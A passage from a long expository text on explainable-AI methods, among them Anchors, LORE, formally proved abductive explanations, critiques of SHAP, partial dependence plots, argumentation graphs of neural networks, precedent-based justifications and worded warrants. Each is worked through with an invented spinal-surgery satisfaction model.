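Anchor users were quicker throughout and usually more accurate, partly because they declined to answer some questions. With one explanation of the income model, LIME users answered roughly 61% of all questions correctly and 28% incorrectly, while anchor users answered 43% correctly and made no mistakes. A surgeon would probably prefer the second pattern, since she can see from a stated boundary when she doesn't know. But LIME users were just as accurate with one explanation of the re-arrest model, and slightly more accurate with two explanations of the income model.

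Most anchors cover few cases. In a simulation with three datasets and three types of model, average precision was between 93% and 99.7%, but average coverage was between 1.1% and 28.6%. Choosing anchors that complement each other raises total coverage considerably. For one re-arrest model, a single anchor covered 4.8% of cases on average, but ten well-chosen anchors together covered about half.

Coverage is lowest near the model's decision boundary. The income model gave one man a 57% probability of earning over $50,000. The anchor for that prediction needed nine conditions out of twelve features, including his country, race, marital status and occupation. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that this reveals little except that he is close to the boundary.

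Whether an anchor is true of the model also depends on D. The single-gap model from earlier predicts dissatisfaction only at a back pain of exactly 6. If all pain levels are equally common, the rule "if back pain is above 3, the model predicts satisfaction" is right for six of the seven levels it covers, so its precision is 86% and it fails the test. In a hospital where only 3% of the patients with back pain above 3 report a 6, the same rule for the same model has a precision of 97% and passes.

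The permitted exceptions also allow two anchors to contradict each other. Ribeiro and colleagues thought this possible but unlikely. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeated their experiments on the same three datasets, generated anchors for every validation case and looked for pairs that could apply to the same case but gave opposite predictions. It found such pairs for every dataset and model. They were often most common for logistic regression, the simplest model in the original experiments. A surgeon could therefore have anchors from two patients that both apply to a third, with one predicting satisfaction and the other dissatisfaction.

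### LORE and its counter-rules

An anchor gives the conditions under which a prediction stays the same, but not those under which it changes. In *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) designed LORE to produce rules for both cases.

LORE first creates about a thousand artificial cases near the original, half with the same prediction and half with the opposite one. It uses a genetic algorithm, which starts from copies of the patient, swaps feature values between copies, replaces some values at random and favours the copies that score best. For the first half, the score of an artificial case z is

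[ 1 if f(z) = f(x) ] + (1 − d(x, z)) − [ 1 if z = x ]

where d is a distance between 0 and 1. The last term discourages exact copies. For the second half, the first term rewards a different prediction instead. After ten rounds, LORE trains a decision tree on the artificial cases and the black box's predictions for them.

A decision tree sorts cases through a series of questions, so the path a case follows can be read as a rule. In an example from the paper, the tree denies a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800, under the rule that clerks aged 25 or under with an income of at most 900 are refused. LORE then finds the paths that lead to the opposite outcome and keeps those with the fewest conditions the applicant fails to meet. Here it keeps two paths, one that requires an income above 900 and one that requires a different job.

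A counter-rule covers a range of altered cases, while a DiCE counterfactual covers only one, but the counter-rule describes the tree, and the black box may give a different decision. In tests on income, credit and criminal-risk data, the tree matched the black box on 96% of the cases it was explaining. But when Guidotti and colleagues altered each case just enough to satisfy a counter-rule, the black box gave the same decision as the tree only 59% of the time, so roughly four in ten changes did not produce the new decision. The software could run the black box on these altered cases and discard the failures, and a user who intends to act on a counter-rule should insist on this check.

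The rules may also change when the software runs again, because both LORE and Anchors rely on random samples. Guidotti and colleagues, who developed LORE, explained each case ten times and measured how far the rules used the same features, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets. For one type of model on the German credit data, LORE scored 0.82 and Anchors 0.32. Several different rules can all be true of one patient, but a surgeon who gets two different rules for the same patient will want to know whether both are correct.

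### Rules that allow no exceptions

A different line of research, associated with Alexey Ignatiev and Joao Marques-Silva, replaces sampling with proof. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, define an abductive explanation as a set X of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take:

for every possible case x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then f(x) = c

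Here v is the patient's actual record and c is the model's prediction for him. The set must also be minimal, meaning that removing any one feature breaks the guarantee.

Suppose a model predicts "satisfied" exactly when a patient's disability score is below 43 and his age is below 73. Our patient is 60 years old, with a disability score of 36 and a back pain score of 4. The procedure starts with all three values fixed and tries to free them in turn. Freeing back pain can't change the prediction, so back pain stays free. A disability score of 50 would change the prediction, so the procedure fixes disability again. It also fixes age again, since the model would predict dissatisfaction at 80. The result is the rule "if disability is 36 and age is 60, the model predicts satisfaction".

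This rule is certainly true of the model, but it covers only 60-year-olds with a disability score of exactly 36. Izza and colleagues therefore "inflate" it, widening each value into a range, as far as the guarantee allows. Disability can take any value from 0 to 42, and age any value up to 72. For this model, the widened rule is the complete rule for predicting satisfaction. It also shows that "his back pain is 4" is a false datum, since it has nothing to do with the prediction.

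Widening also distinguishes the falling and step models, which gave our patient the same SHAP contribution. With a cutoff of 0.5, the range around his back pain score of 4 is 0 to 5 in the falling model and 4 to 10 in the step model. The surgeon can see from these ranges that mild pain favours satisfaction in the falling model, while severe pain favours it in the step model.

For the single-gap model, an unbroken range around 4 again stops at 5, so this model and the falling model yield the same rule. The rule is true of both, but it leaves open what happens at 7 and above. The software can avoid this by testing each pain level separately, which would give every level except 6. Izza and colleagues do this for models made of decision trees, because these models compare each feature with only a limited number of thresholds.

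A range also explains only the predicted category. Between 0 and 5, the falling model's score drops from 1 to 0.5, but the same rule covers every patient in the range. The surgeon can't learn from the range whether a little less pain would make satisfaction more likely.

Some models do not fit into ranges. Suppose a model predicts satisfaction whenever disability and age add up to less than 100, and our patient's total is 96. If the software widens disability first, it finds the rule "disability up to 39 and age up to 60". If it starts with age, it finds "disability up to 36 and age up to 63". Both rules are true, but neither shows that the model adds the two numbers, so a surgeon might believe that 60 or 63 was a fixed age limit.

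There may also be several explanations to choose from. If the first model predicts dissatisfaction for a patient with a disability score of 50 and an age of 80, either fact is enough by itself for that prediction. The widened rules are "disability of 43 or more" and "age of 73 or more". An explanation that mentions only his age would leave out the fact that his disability, which physiotherapy might reduce, is a second, independent obstacle.

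### Size and running time

To prove a rule, the software has to show that it has no exceptions. For a random forest, Izza and colleagues translate all the trees into one logical formula and use a solver to search for a case that meets the rule's conditions but gets a different prediction. The method requires access to the model's internal structure, so an outsider who can only run the model can't use it.

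They tested forests of 100 trees, each between 3 and 10 levels deep, on 38 public datasets with 4 to 64 features. Computing a widened explanation on an ordinary laptop took 7 seconds on average, and the averages for individual datasets ranged from 0.02 to 144 seconds. These forests are fairly small, and Izza and colleagues acknowledge that formal methods do not scale to some kinds of model.

The length of the rules may trouble a surgeon more than the wait. Explanations contained an average of 2.2 features on loan data with 9 features, 12.3 on the German credit data, and 35.9 on sonar measurements with 60 features. A rule with 36 conditions has the form of a warrant, but nobody could keep it in mind or compare it with experience.

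The rules are this long partly because they must be guaranteed to hold in every possible case. Those cases include patients who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old who has had back pain for 30 years, and a condition may be in the rule only to exclude them. Anchors avoids some of this by drawing on real records, but it allows exceptions. Widening the range of allowed values can't help with yes/no features, because a feature that may take both values no longer belongs in the rule. On three of the 38 datasets, the software could not widen anything.

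### The relevance critique of SHAP

Abductive explanations also provide a standard for judging feature attributions. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it occurs in at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) argues that an irrelevant feature should have no importance. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows that exact Shapley values can assign importance to irrelevant features, even in very small models.

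Their simplest example has three yes/no features. Applied to surgery, the model predicts satisfaction only when the pain is recent and mild, or long-standing with low disability. For a patient with recent, severe pain and low disability, it predicts dissatisfaction, and the only abductive explanation is that his pain is recent and severe. Low disability is therefore irrelevant, but its Shapley value is 1/8. For another patient, with recent, mild pain and low disability, recent onset is relevant but has a Shapley value of 0.

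Huang and Marques-Silva found models with four features in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one. The same happens in this invented model. It predicts that patients with recent pain will be satisfied unless they have both severe pain and high disability. It predicts that patients with long-standing pain will be satisfied only if they have severe pain, have high disability and are under 60. The four features are independent and each is true of half the patients, so the average output is 0.4375. For a patient under 60 with recent pain, severe pain and high disability, the model predicts "not satisfied", or 0.

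| Fact about the patient | SHAP contribution | Part of the abductive explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| Severe pain | −0.234 | Yes |
| High disability | −0.234 | Yes |
| Under 60 | +0.057 | No |
| Recent pain | −0.026 | Yes |

His age cannot affect this prediction as long as his pain is recent. But if his pain were long-standing and his symptoms were the same, the model would predict satisfaction. SHAP still gives his age about twice as large a contribution as the recent onset. If a surgeon used the three highest-ranked facts as the conditions of a rule, the rule would include his age but not the recent onset, and it would be false.

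*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) describes such values as misleading for human decision makers. A defender of SHAP can reply that the values are correct answers to a different question. Before we know when this patient's pain began, learning that he is under 60 raises the model's expected output, so SHAP credits age for the orders in which it comes before onset. Recent onset receives little credit because it raises the expected output in some orders and lowers it in others.

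Huang and Marques-Silva point out that earlier work on Shapley values said any feature without influence on the prediction would get a contribution of zero. The theorem behind SHAP guarantees this only for features that never change the model's output for anyone, and age changes it for some patients with long-standing pain. The examples are therefore consistent with the theorem, but they refute the common reading of SHAP's ranking as a list of what the prediction depends on.

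"Irrelevant" also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary use. Izza and colleagues describe a model that grades students on the higher of two marks, a research project mark and a weighted average in which the exam counts for 60%. A student with a quiz mark of 5, an exam mark of 10 and a project mark of 8 gets a B. The quiz and project marks guarantee the B by themselves, so the exam is irrelevant, even though it has the largest weight and the student got full marks on it. The student might reasonably object to an explanation that leaves out the exam.

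As an alternative to SHAP, Huang and Marques-Silva suggest ranking features by how often they occur in abductive explanations, giving more weight to shorter explanations. Irrelevant features would then score zero. But the software would have to list every explanation, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of features. The result would still be one number per feature, not a rule.

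### Summaries of the whole model

Rules for single cases leave the surgeon with a growing collection of fragments. A partial dependence plot, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, instead shows how a model responds to one feature on average. To find the height of the curve at a back pain of v, the software sets every patient's back pain to v, leaves their other features unchanged, and averages the model's outputs:

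PD(v) = (1/n) Σ f(v, other features of patient i)

This is the surgeon's experiment of entering one patient with eleven different pain scores, repeated for n patients, with the results averaged. The plot completely describes models that use only back pain, such as the falling and step models.

An average can hide a feature's effect when features interact. For the earlier model that requires exactly one of mild pain and recent pain, the plot is flat at 0.5, because the model predicts satisfaction for half the patients whether or not the pain is mild. A reader could conclude from the plot that mild pain makes no difference, although changing it reverses the prediction for every patient.

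A sloping plot can mislead too. Suppose each extra point of back pain lowers the score by 0.03 for three quarters of the patients and raises it by 0.03 for the rest. The plot then falls by 0.015 per point. "More pain lowers the score on average" is true of the model, but it is the wrong warrant for a quarter of the patients, and the plot does not identify them. Drawing a separate curve for each patient would show the opposing effects but make the plot much busier.

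A global surrogate approximates the black box on all cases, while LIME and LORE do so only near a single case. If the surrogate is a decision tree, each path through it is a rule. If it is a weighted sum, the sign of each weight shows whether the feature raises or lowers the output. The surrogate's form limits which models it can reproduce. For the model that requires exactly one of two features, the best weighted sum gives both features a weight of zero, while a tree with two levels of questions reproduces the model exactly.

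Guidotti and colleagues compared LORE with a single tree trained on the black box's predictions for all test cases. The single tree agreed with the black box on about 90% of the cases it explained. On a stricter measure of imitation, from 0 to 1, it scored 0.94 on the criminal-risk data, 0.75 on the income data and only 0.57 on the German credit data. Two of the three trees were twelve levels deep. Even with only yes/no questions, a tree that deep can have 4,096 end points, which is too many for it to work as a summary.

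High overall agreement doesn't mean that any particular rule is reliable. If 5% of patients have had a previous back operation, a surrogate can disagree with the black box on all of them and still agree with it 95% of the time. Ribeiro and colleagues object to global imitation in general because users can't tell where the simple model is faithful and may draw false conclusions where it isn't. The surgeon would need the rate of agreement among patients covered by the rule she wants to cite, and preferably among those who resemble her patient.

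### Why the rule holds

None of these methods supplies backing. A proved rule such as "disability below 43 and age below 73" is true of the model and may cover a large share of patients, but the proof concerns only what the model predicts. The re-arrest anchor describes the model accurately, but a judge would still have no good reason to accept that an unmarried black man with one prior offence will offend again.

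With an explicit rule, however, the surgeon can look for backing elsewhere. She could search the hospital's records for past patients with a disability score below 43 and an age below 73, and count how many were satisfied after surgery. If 2,400 out of 3,000 were, the rule would have a success rate of 80%, which she could compare with the rate among all other patients. An anchor's precision does not provide this figure, because it measures agreement with the model, not with patients' outcomes. To learn why less disabled patients do better, she would still have to turn to medical research, as physicians did to find the reason for MYCIN's tetracycline rule.

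## Argument graphs and precedents (from 2020)

Anchors and abductive explanations relate a model's inputs to its outputs. Researchers in computational argumentation, a branch of AI that studies how arguments support and oppose each other, have also studied the steps in between. They represent the inside of a neural network as a graph of arguments, in which some nodes support the prediction and others oppose it.

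### A debate as a graph

In the simplest kind of argument graph, which Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995, each argument is a node and the only relation between nodes is attack. Suppose argument A is that the patient will be satisfied with surgery, B is that he has an infection, and C is that the laboratory mixed up his blood sample. B attacks A, and C attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so a reasonable person accepts C, rejects B and can still accept A.

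According to Čyras, Rago and colleagues (2021), in *Argumentative XAI*, later versions added a relation of support and a number for each argument's strength. Both additions matter for predictions, because a model usually weighs many small considerations and returns a probability. One common rule computes the strength of an argument c as

s(c) = φ( b + Σ wᵢ aᵢ ), with φ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where aᵢ is the value of node i, wᵢ is the weight of the edge from i to c, and b fixes how strong c is before anyone considers the other nodes. Many artificial neurons compute their output in exactly this way. A network of such neurons is therefore already an argument graph, and the only question is how to read it.

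The smallest useful graph has three nodes: back pain, disability and the claim "satisfied". Suppose back pain is measured as its difference from an average of 6, with a weight of −0.5, and disability as its difference from an average of 26, with a weight of −0.05. With b = 0, the claim starts at a strength of 0.5. Our patient's back pain of 4 is 2 below the average, and −0.5 × −2 = +1, so it supports the claim. His disability score of 36 is 10 above the average, and −0.05 × 10 = −0.5, so it attacks the claim. The total is 0.5, which gives the claim a strength of 0.62. It would have been 0.38 without the support and 0.73 without the attack.

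The engineer could also have entered the raw scores and raised b to 4.3. Back pain then contributes −0.5 × 4 = −2 and disability −0.05 × 36 = −1.8, and the total is still 0.5. Every patient gets the same prediction as before, but both features now attack the claim, which starts from a strength of 0.99. Recoding alone can therefore turn "his back pain is 4" from a support into an attack. The sign of an edge depends on a reference point, much as a SHAP contribution does, and here the reference point is whatever value the engineer coded as zero.

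### Deep Argumentative Explanations

LIME and SHAP link each feature directly to the prediction. In *Deep Argumentative Explanations*, Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2020) call such explanations "flat" and build graphs that include neurons from the hidden layers, between input and output. They first choose which neurons, or groups of neurons, become arguments. Then they classify each connection. In their basic version, a neuron supports the next one if its activation multiplied by the connection's weight is positive, and attacks it if the product is negative. Finally, they decide how much of the graph to show and how to label it.

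Albini and colleagues' main example is a network that sorts news articles into four topics. It reads up to 150 words and passes them through 20 filters, each of which reacts to certain short phrases. For one article the graph had 73 arguments, so the display kept only the three strongest supporters and attackers. Because a filter has no name that a reader would understand, they label it with a word cloud of the phrases that activated it most in 1,000 training texts. Clicking on the cloud shows which words in the current article fed into the filter.

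The word cloud is a warrant as well as a datum. If a filter supports "Business" and its cloud shows phrases about shares and profits, the reader learns that such phrases count towards "Business" in other articles too. The warrant is crude because the reader has to work out what the phrases have in common.

Albini and colleagues also paired each case with a slightly altered one, for example an article translated into French and back, and kept the pairs with nearly the same prediction. The hidden activations still differed by 19.2% to 41.3% on average, depending on the network. Two similar cases can thus get the same prediction through rather different hidden activations. This is a good reason to look at the hidden layers, because a flat explanation cannot show the difference.

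They propose a standard called deep fidelity, under which explanations should be similar when the inputs, outputs and hidden activations are all similar. When they restricted the comparison to pairs with similar activations, the average difference between the strengths of the hidden arguments fell by between 32.2% and 55.8%. I would not give this much weight, because the software computes those strengths from the network's own activations and weights. The result confirms that the graph follows the network, but it doesn't show that a reader will infer the right rule from the graph.

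A separate test of readers involved 72 people recruited online. In over 97% of answers, participants who were shown a word cloud picked a topic that the filter strongly supported. They found the phrase that best matched a cloud in 65.5% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. They identified the right topic over 80% of the time from only the strongest supporter and the strongest attacker, without seeing the article. They also thought the graphs gave more insight into the network than LIME or SHAP did.

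These are good results for hidden neurons, which most people regard as unreadable. But the researchers used only articles that the network had classified with a probability above 0.95, and the topic of a phrase about share prices is easy to guess. In most of these cases, the participants' own warrants were probably the same as the network's. A test relevant to the surgeon would need a network with a rule she does not expect.

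### SpArX and Berman's objection

Such graphs grow quickly. For an image network, Albini and colleagues counted up to 1,472,224 arguments in a single graph, and showed the user eight of the 512 filters. *SpArX* (2023), by Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni, instead shrinks the network. It merges each group of hidden neurons that respond alike into one neuron, then translates the smaller network into an argument graph. The graph can cover the whole model or the neighbourhood of one case.

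The paper's starting point is that an explanation can agree with a network's inputs and outputs without being faithful to its mechanics. In its experiments, SpArX gave more faithful explanations than existing approaches, including LIME. The graph is an exact translation of the smaller network, not of the original. The surgeon therefore gets a surrogate model, which keeps the original's layers but has to be checked like any other surrogate. Researchers are still working on the compression step. *ILLC* (2025) compresses the network one layer at a time to stay closer to its structure, and Peacock, Mansi and colleagues study how compression affects the explanations in *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks*. The explanations in that study include scores for each argument and each edge, so a graph meant to replace attribution scores may need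 them too, which is a little discouraging.

Berman objects that feature attributions do not convey which property of a value counts. The objection applies equally to a graph with only features and a prediction.

Hidden nodes make the matter more complicated, as the earlier model that requires exactly one of mild pain and recent pain can show. A small network computes it with two hidden neurons:

h₁ = max(0, mild − recent), h₂ = max(0, recent − mild), score = h₁ + h₂

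In the graph of the whole network, mild pain supports h₁ and recent pain attacks it, while the reverse is true for h₂. Both hidden nodes support the prediction. A reader can label h₁ "mild but not recent" and h₂ "recent but not mild" to get the complete rule, which neither patient's SHAP contributions contained. *SpArX* uses a similar function to show that hidden nodes can reveal what a network has learned.

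The graph for a single patient can leave out the rule again. For the patient with mild, long-standing pain, "recent" has the value 0, so its weighted input is also 0, and the sign rule of Albini and colleagues gives recent pain no edge. The surgeon sees that mild pain supports h₁ and that h₁ supports the prediction, but cannot tell that recent pain would have cancelled the effect.

Berman's objection applies again when features are numerical. Suppose a hidden neuron switches on when back pain exceeds 3.5 and then supports "satisfied". The edge from back pain to this neuron is positive for our patient, and it would be equally positive if the threshold were 1. A drawing of signed edges doesn't show the threshold, which is stored in the neuron's constant b.

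Strengths can mislead as well. Consider a model with the score

0.3 + 0.1 · pain − 0.2 · max(0, pain − 4)

Raising a patient's back pain from 6 to 7 lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.4. But at 6, one path contributes +0.6 and the other −0.4, so a reader who weighs the two would conclude that back pain supports the prediction on balance.

Printing every weight and constant on the graph avoids these problems, but the graph then reproduces the whole network. This is a perfectly good explanation of a network with two hidden neurons, but one with two thousand remains a black box. So I think Berman's objection holds for graphs of signs and strengths, but small graphs of whole models can overcome it.

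### Descriptive accuracy

One can test whether an edge's sign is justified. Albini, Rago and colleagues (2023) do this in *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation*, using definitions taken partly from Toulmin. They treat the prediction as the claim, the listed features as the data, and the link between them as an unstated warrant. An explanation is descriptively accurate if a suitable warrant "can be identified in the behavior of the system". They define three forms of descriptive accuracy.

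- An explanation has *naive* accuracy if, for each feature it lists, some change to that feature alone would change the probability of the prediction.
- *Dialectical* accuracy also concerns direction. If a feature counts as a positive reason, every other value of that feature must give the prediction a lower probability, with the rest of the case unchanged. For a negative reason, every other value must give it a higher one.
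- *Structural* accuracy requires each edge in the explanation to match a direct dependence in the model. It applies only to models with a known structure, such as a chain in which one classifier's output feeds the next.

In their example, a model predicts an economic event from four yes/no features, and SHAP assigns currency devaluation a contribution of +0.03. Changing that feature alone leaves the probability at exactly 1, so the explanation fails even the naive test. Huang and Marques-Silva reached a similar conclusion about SHAP using abductive explanations.

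Albini and colleagues then counted failures in seven datasets. The figures below, from *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation*, give the share of listed reasons that failed each test, averaged over 100 cases and rounded.

| Data | SHAP, naive | LIME, naive | SHAP, dialectical | LIME, dialectical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle landings | 0% | 0% | 16% | 17% |
| California housing | 0% | 0% | 17% | 17% |
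| German credit | 0% | 0% | 55% | 50% |
| Insurance | 0% | 60% | 79% | 93% |
| Child (medical) | 0% | 64% | 75% | 91% |
| Home equity credit | 52% | 62% | 94% | 98% |
| LendingClub | 16% | 73% | 94% | 99% |

LIME and SHAP also failed the structural test for 67% to 100% of reasons in the last four datasets. This is largely because the models for those datasets pass information through intermediate variables, while LIME and SHAP are meant only to link each feature directly to the prediction.

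The test behind the dialectical figures is stricter than it sounds, so the figures are less damning than they look. In the falling model from earlier, a reader told that a back pain of 4 supports satisfaction will rightly infer that less pain is better. The explanation still fails the test, because a back pain of 3 would have given a higher score. Only a back pain of 0 could pass as a positive reason. In the single-gap model, 4 gives the highest score, so the same explanation passes even though it would lead the reader to infer wrongly that less pain is better. The definition works well for yes/no features, where "every other value" means one value. For a pain scale, it requires the patient to have the best possible value, which is not what people usually mean by a reason.

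The naive test has a problem too. In the earlier example, the patient's disability and age were each enough for a prediction of dissatisfaction. Changing only one of them doesn't change the prediction, so a naively accurate explanation can't include either, even though together they are the whole reason for the prediction.

Albini and colleagues designed an explanation to satisfy all three definitions. Their method tries every alternative value of each variable and keeps only the edges that pass. This takes little compute, since the number of model runs grows in proportion to the total number of values. For our patient in the falling model, however, it would keep no edges. An empty explanation satisfies all three definitions because it has no edges that could fail them.

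Potyka, Yin and Toni had raised this sort of worry in 2022. They distinguished correctness (everything the explanation presents as having an effect does have one) from completeness (everything that has an effect appears in the explanation). Researchers had concentrated on correctness, and Potyka and his co-authors discussed the problems that arise when completeness is ignored. Albini and colleagues acknowledge that one could require omitted features to be irrelevant, but they decided against it because an explanation may leave out a feature that matters only a little, whereas any feature it includes should matter. This is a fair defence of short explanations, but it does not justify empty ones. A warrant needs some completeness in any case, because a rule that omits "unless the pain is recent" is false even if the rest of it is correct.

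Their user study tested whether people read the arrows as intended. Of 72 people recruited online, 40 passed the attention checks. Participants saw six graphs about how to land a space shuttle and said how they thought the probability would change if a green arrow marked "+" or a red arrow marked "−" were added. Most expected a rise for green and a fall for red, which is unsurprising given the labels. The questions did not cover what would happen if the wind were stronger, though the answers would have shown which warrant participants had supplied.

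Altruist, another program described in the paper, comes closer to this question. The program, by Mollas and others, rests on the assumption that users expect a feature with a positive score to raise the output as its value rises. It alters the value, runs the model, and labels the score untruthful if the output moves the other way. In effect, it tests a guess about the reader's warrant on her behalf. With such a check, participants in the loan study by Chromik and colleagues might have been slower to call the model illogical.

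### Arguing from past cases

Lawyers have long argued without a general rule by pointing to a precedent. Argumentation researchers have built classifiers on this idea. Čyras and colleagues describe systems that treat past cases with known outcomes as arguments, and decide a new case by working out which arguments survive attack. One of these systems predicts the fate of legislation. *Deep Arguing* (2026) combines the approach with neural networks. Each data point is an argument, and the model learns which arguments attack or support each other. The paper reports performance competitive with ordinary deep networks on tabular and image data.

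Henry Prakken and Rosa Ratsma use precedents to explain the predictions of any model, including a black box. Their method adopts *a fortiori* reasoning ("with even stronger reason"). Suppose the records contain a satisfied patient with a back pain score of 6 and a disability score of 45. If even that patient was satisfied, then surely our patient, with a back pain score of 4 and a disability score of 36, will be too.

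The argument works only if less pain and less disability both favour satisfaction. Those two assumptions are the warrant. Its general form is that if a past case had outcome o, and the new case is at least as favourable to o on every feature, then the new case also has outcome o. To apply it, someone must first decide whether higher or lower values of each feature favour o, using either medical knowledge or a pattern in the data such as a correlation.

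Often no past case is weaker on every feature. If our patient is older than the precedent, an opponent can point out the difference, and the defender can reply that our patient's lower disability makes up for it. Prakken and Ratsma turn these moves into an argument graph, in which the explanation is a way of winning the debate. The surgeon can follow the exchange easily because it resembles a discussion between colleagues. She also sees a real past patient, which SHAP never shows her. If the records contain that patient's actual outcome rather than just the model's prediction, the case provides a little backing.

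But the directions come from outside the model. The step model predicts satisfaction at back pain levels of 6 and 4, so the surgeon can cite the precedent and the argument succeeds. Its warrant is that less pain is better, although the step model uses the opposite direction. Peters, Bex and Prakken, who developed the method further in 2023, rightly call its output a justification. It gives the surgeon a reason to accept the prediction, which may differ from the basis on which the model made it.

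The cases may contradict the assumed directions. A second past patient, with a back pain of 3 and a disability score of 30, might have been dissatisfied. Our patient is better off than the first on both features, so he should be satisfied, but he is also worse off than the second on both, so he should be dissatisfied. The two *a fortiori* arguments are equally good. Almost any real set of patient records will contain such conflicting pairs of cases, because outcomes depend on many things that nobody recorded.

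Deleting cases until no conflict remains would mean discarding real patients for not fitting a theory. Peters, Bex and Prakken prefer to rank precedents by authority, which depends on how far the other cases agree with them. Suppose that 90% of the patients who were at least as well off as the first precedent were satisfied, while only 60% of those at least as badly off as the second were dissatisfied. The first is then the better case to cite. The warrant now holds only generally, and the percentage indicates roughly how far one can rely on it. Many conflicts involving the same feature are also a sign that its direction is wrong, and the surgeon would do well to ask about it before accepting any argument that uses it.

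### Circuits in language models

Graphs of a network's insides have since been used to study language models, which are far larger than the models discussed above. In 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing. They replace parts of the model with units that are easier to interpret, then draw a graph of which active units strengthen or weaken others as the model produces the next word for a single prompt. They then suppress some of the units in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts. A graph that passes gives a partly tested causal account of how the model handled that prompt, which is more than an attribution over the input words can offer. The account is incomplete because the method takes the model's attention patterns as given and the replacement units fail to capture some of what the model computes.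 It also applies to one prompt and is not a general rule. Ameisen and colleagues would like to interpret the connections between units independently of any prompt, but many of those connections link units that are rarely active together, and they list understanding these global circuits as an unsolved problem.

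## Warrants supplied in words (from 2022)

Surgeons are more likely to read a sentence or two beside a prediction than to look at an argument graph or a circuit. Since 2022, several research groups have tried to put the missing rule into that text. Their methods differ mainly in where the rule comes from, which affects what the rule can accurately describe.

The rule that patients with milder back pain are more satisfied after surgery is true of the world if it holds for patients in general, of the training data if it holds for the patients in the hospital's records, and of the model if the predicted satisfaction rises as pain falls. It can be true of one of these and false of another. For example, patients with mild pain might have returned the hospital's questionnaire only when something had gone wrong. The records would then show that such patients are mostly dissatisfied, even if most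 of them were happy with the result. A network trained on these records might learn the reverse rule, or it might ignore back pain and rely on the disability score. The surgeon needs medical research to check the rule against the world. She can check it against the training data by counting records, and against the model only by running or inspecting the model.

### Wording that implies a rule

Cinà and colleagues (2023) explained predictions of adverse outcomes after discharge from intensive care by showing feature attributions next to average values. For our patient, such a display might read "back pain 4, average 5.5, supports satisfaction". Every item is correct and the display contains no rule, but most readers will conclude that milder pain is better, which is false for the step model. A developer who proofreads the display won't find the mistake, because the false rule isn't printed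 there.

Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) put the rule into the wording of a counterfactual, with phrases such as "back pain is too high". The counterfactual itself gives only two outputs of the model, but "too high" also implies a limit, with good values below it and bad values above.

A program could test this before using the phrase by entering one patient with every possible pain score, as the surgeon did. The falling model would pass, but the single-gap model would fail for a patient with a back pain score of 6, because "too low" is equally justified for that patient.

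### Summaries with a degree of truth

Fuzzy logic allows a statement to be partly true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Kaczmarek-Majer and colleagues (2022) used it to add general sentences, each with its degree of truth, to a ranking of features. In the surgical example, low back pain might rank first, and the accompanying sentence would be "Among patients with a high predicted probability of being satisfied, most have low back pain."

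The following calculation uses a standard formula and five invented patients. Let R be the degree to which a patient's predicted probability is high. R is 0 for probabilities up to 0.5, rises steadily to 1 at 0.8, and stays at 1 above that. Let P be the degree to which a patient's back pain is low. P is 1 for scores up to 2, falls steadily to 0 at 6, and stays at 0 above that.

| Predicted probability | Back pain | R (high probability) | P (low pain) | Smaller of R and P |
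|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.71 | 4 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.68 | 7 | 0.6 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.56 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Total | | 3.5 | | 2.45 |

The share of high-probability patients with low pain is 2.45 / 3.5 = 0.70. The degree to which "most" is true of this share depends on how the developer defines the word. If "most" is false up to a share of 0.3, fully true from 0.8, and its truth rises linearly in between, the degree of truth is 2 × 0.70 − 0.6 = 0.80. If "most" is instead false up to 0.5 and fully true from 0.9, the degree of truth for the same patients is 0.50.

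More seriously, the summary supports an inference from predicted satisfaction to low pain, whereas a warrant for the surgeon's patient has to support one from low pain to predicted satisfaction. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients have low pain, and the model uses only age, which is unrelated to pain. If it gives 200 patients a high probability of satisfaction, about 160 of them will have low pain, because 80% of all patients do. The summary is then true, even though the model never uses back pain and gives a high probability to only about 160 of the 800 patients with low pain.

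Comparing the 200 patients with the other 800 would expose this case, since the share with low pain is the same in both groups. The comparison would not help if the model used only disability and patients with low disability also tended to have low pain. The summary describes a pattern in the records and the model's predictions, and a feature can be part of that pattern even if the model does not use it.

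### Knowledge from outside the model

A rule can also come from people or texts with no connection to the model. In 2024 Isabel Feustel and three co-authors presented a dialogue system that draws on hand-written knowledge about the subject of the prediction, and in 2025 Carolin Schindler and colleagues automated the collection of such knowledge from documents. If a loan applicant asks why the length of the loan matters, such a system can reply that lenders prefer shorter loans because the borrower is more likely to repay them. This is a warrant with some backing, which none of the methods discussed so far provides. But it describes lenders, and the model may treat long loans differently.

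Feustel, Schindler and colleagues (2025) describe the automated version in *Towards a Deeper Understanding*. The software searches documents for argumentative statements and groups them by feature. It arranges each group as a tree of supporting and attacking arguments under a claim such as "Savings are relevant for acquiring a credit". The claim leaves out whether more savings help. When a user asks for more, the system picks one of the arguments under the claim at random, and it moves down the tree if the user keeps asking.

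The results need supervision. When a user in a sample conversation asks how the duration of the loan affects the chance of approval, the system answers that lenders might look more favourably on larger amounts for home improvements or business expansion than for discretionary spending. This answer does not address duration. Feustel and her co-authors also found that web articles rarely answered the questions users would ask, so they had language models write additional documents, checked the sources by hand and edited the finished trees.

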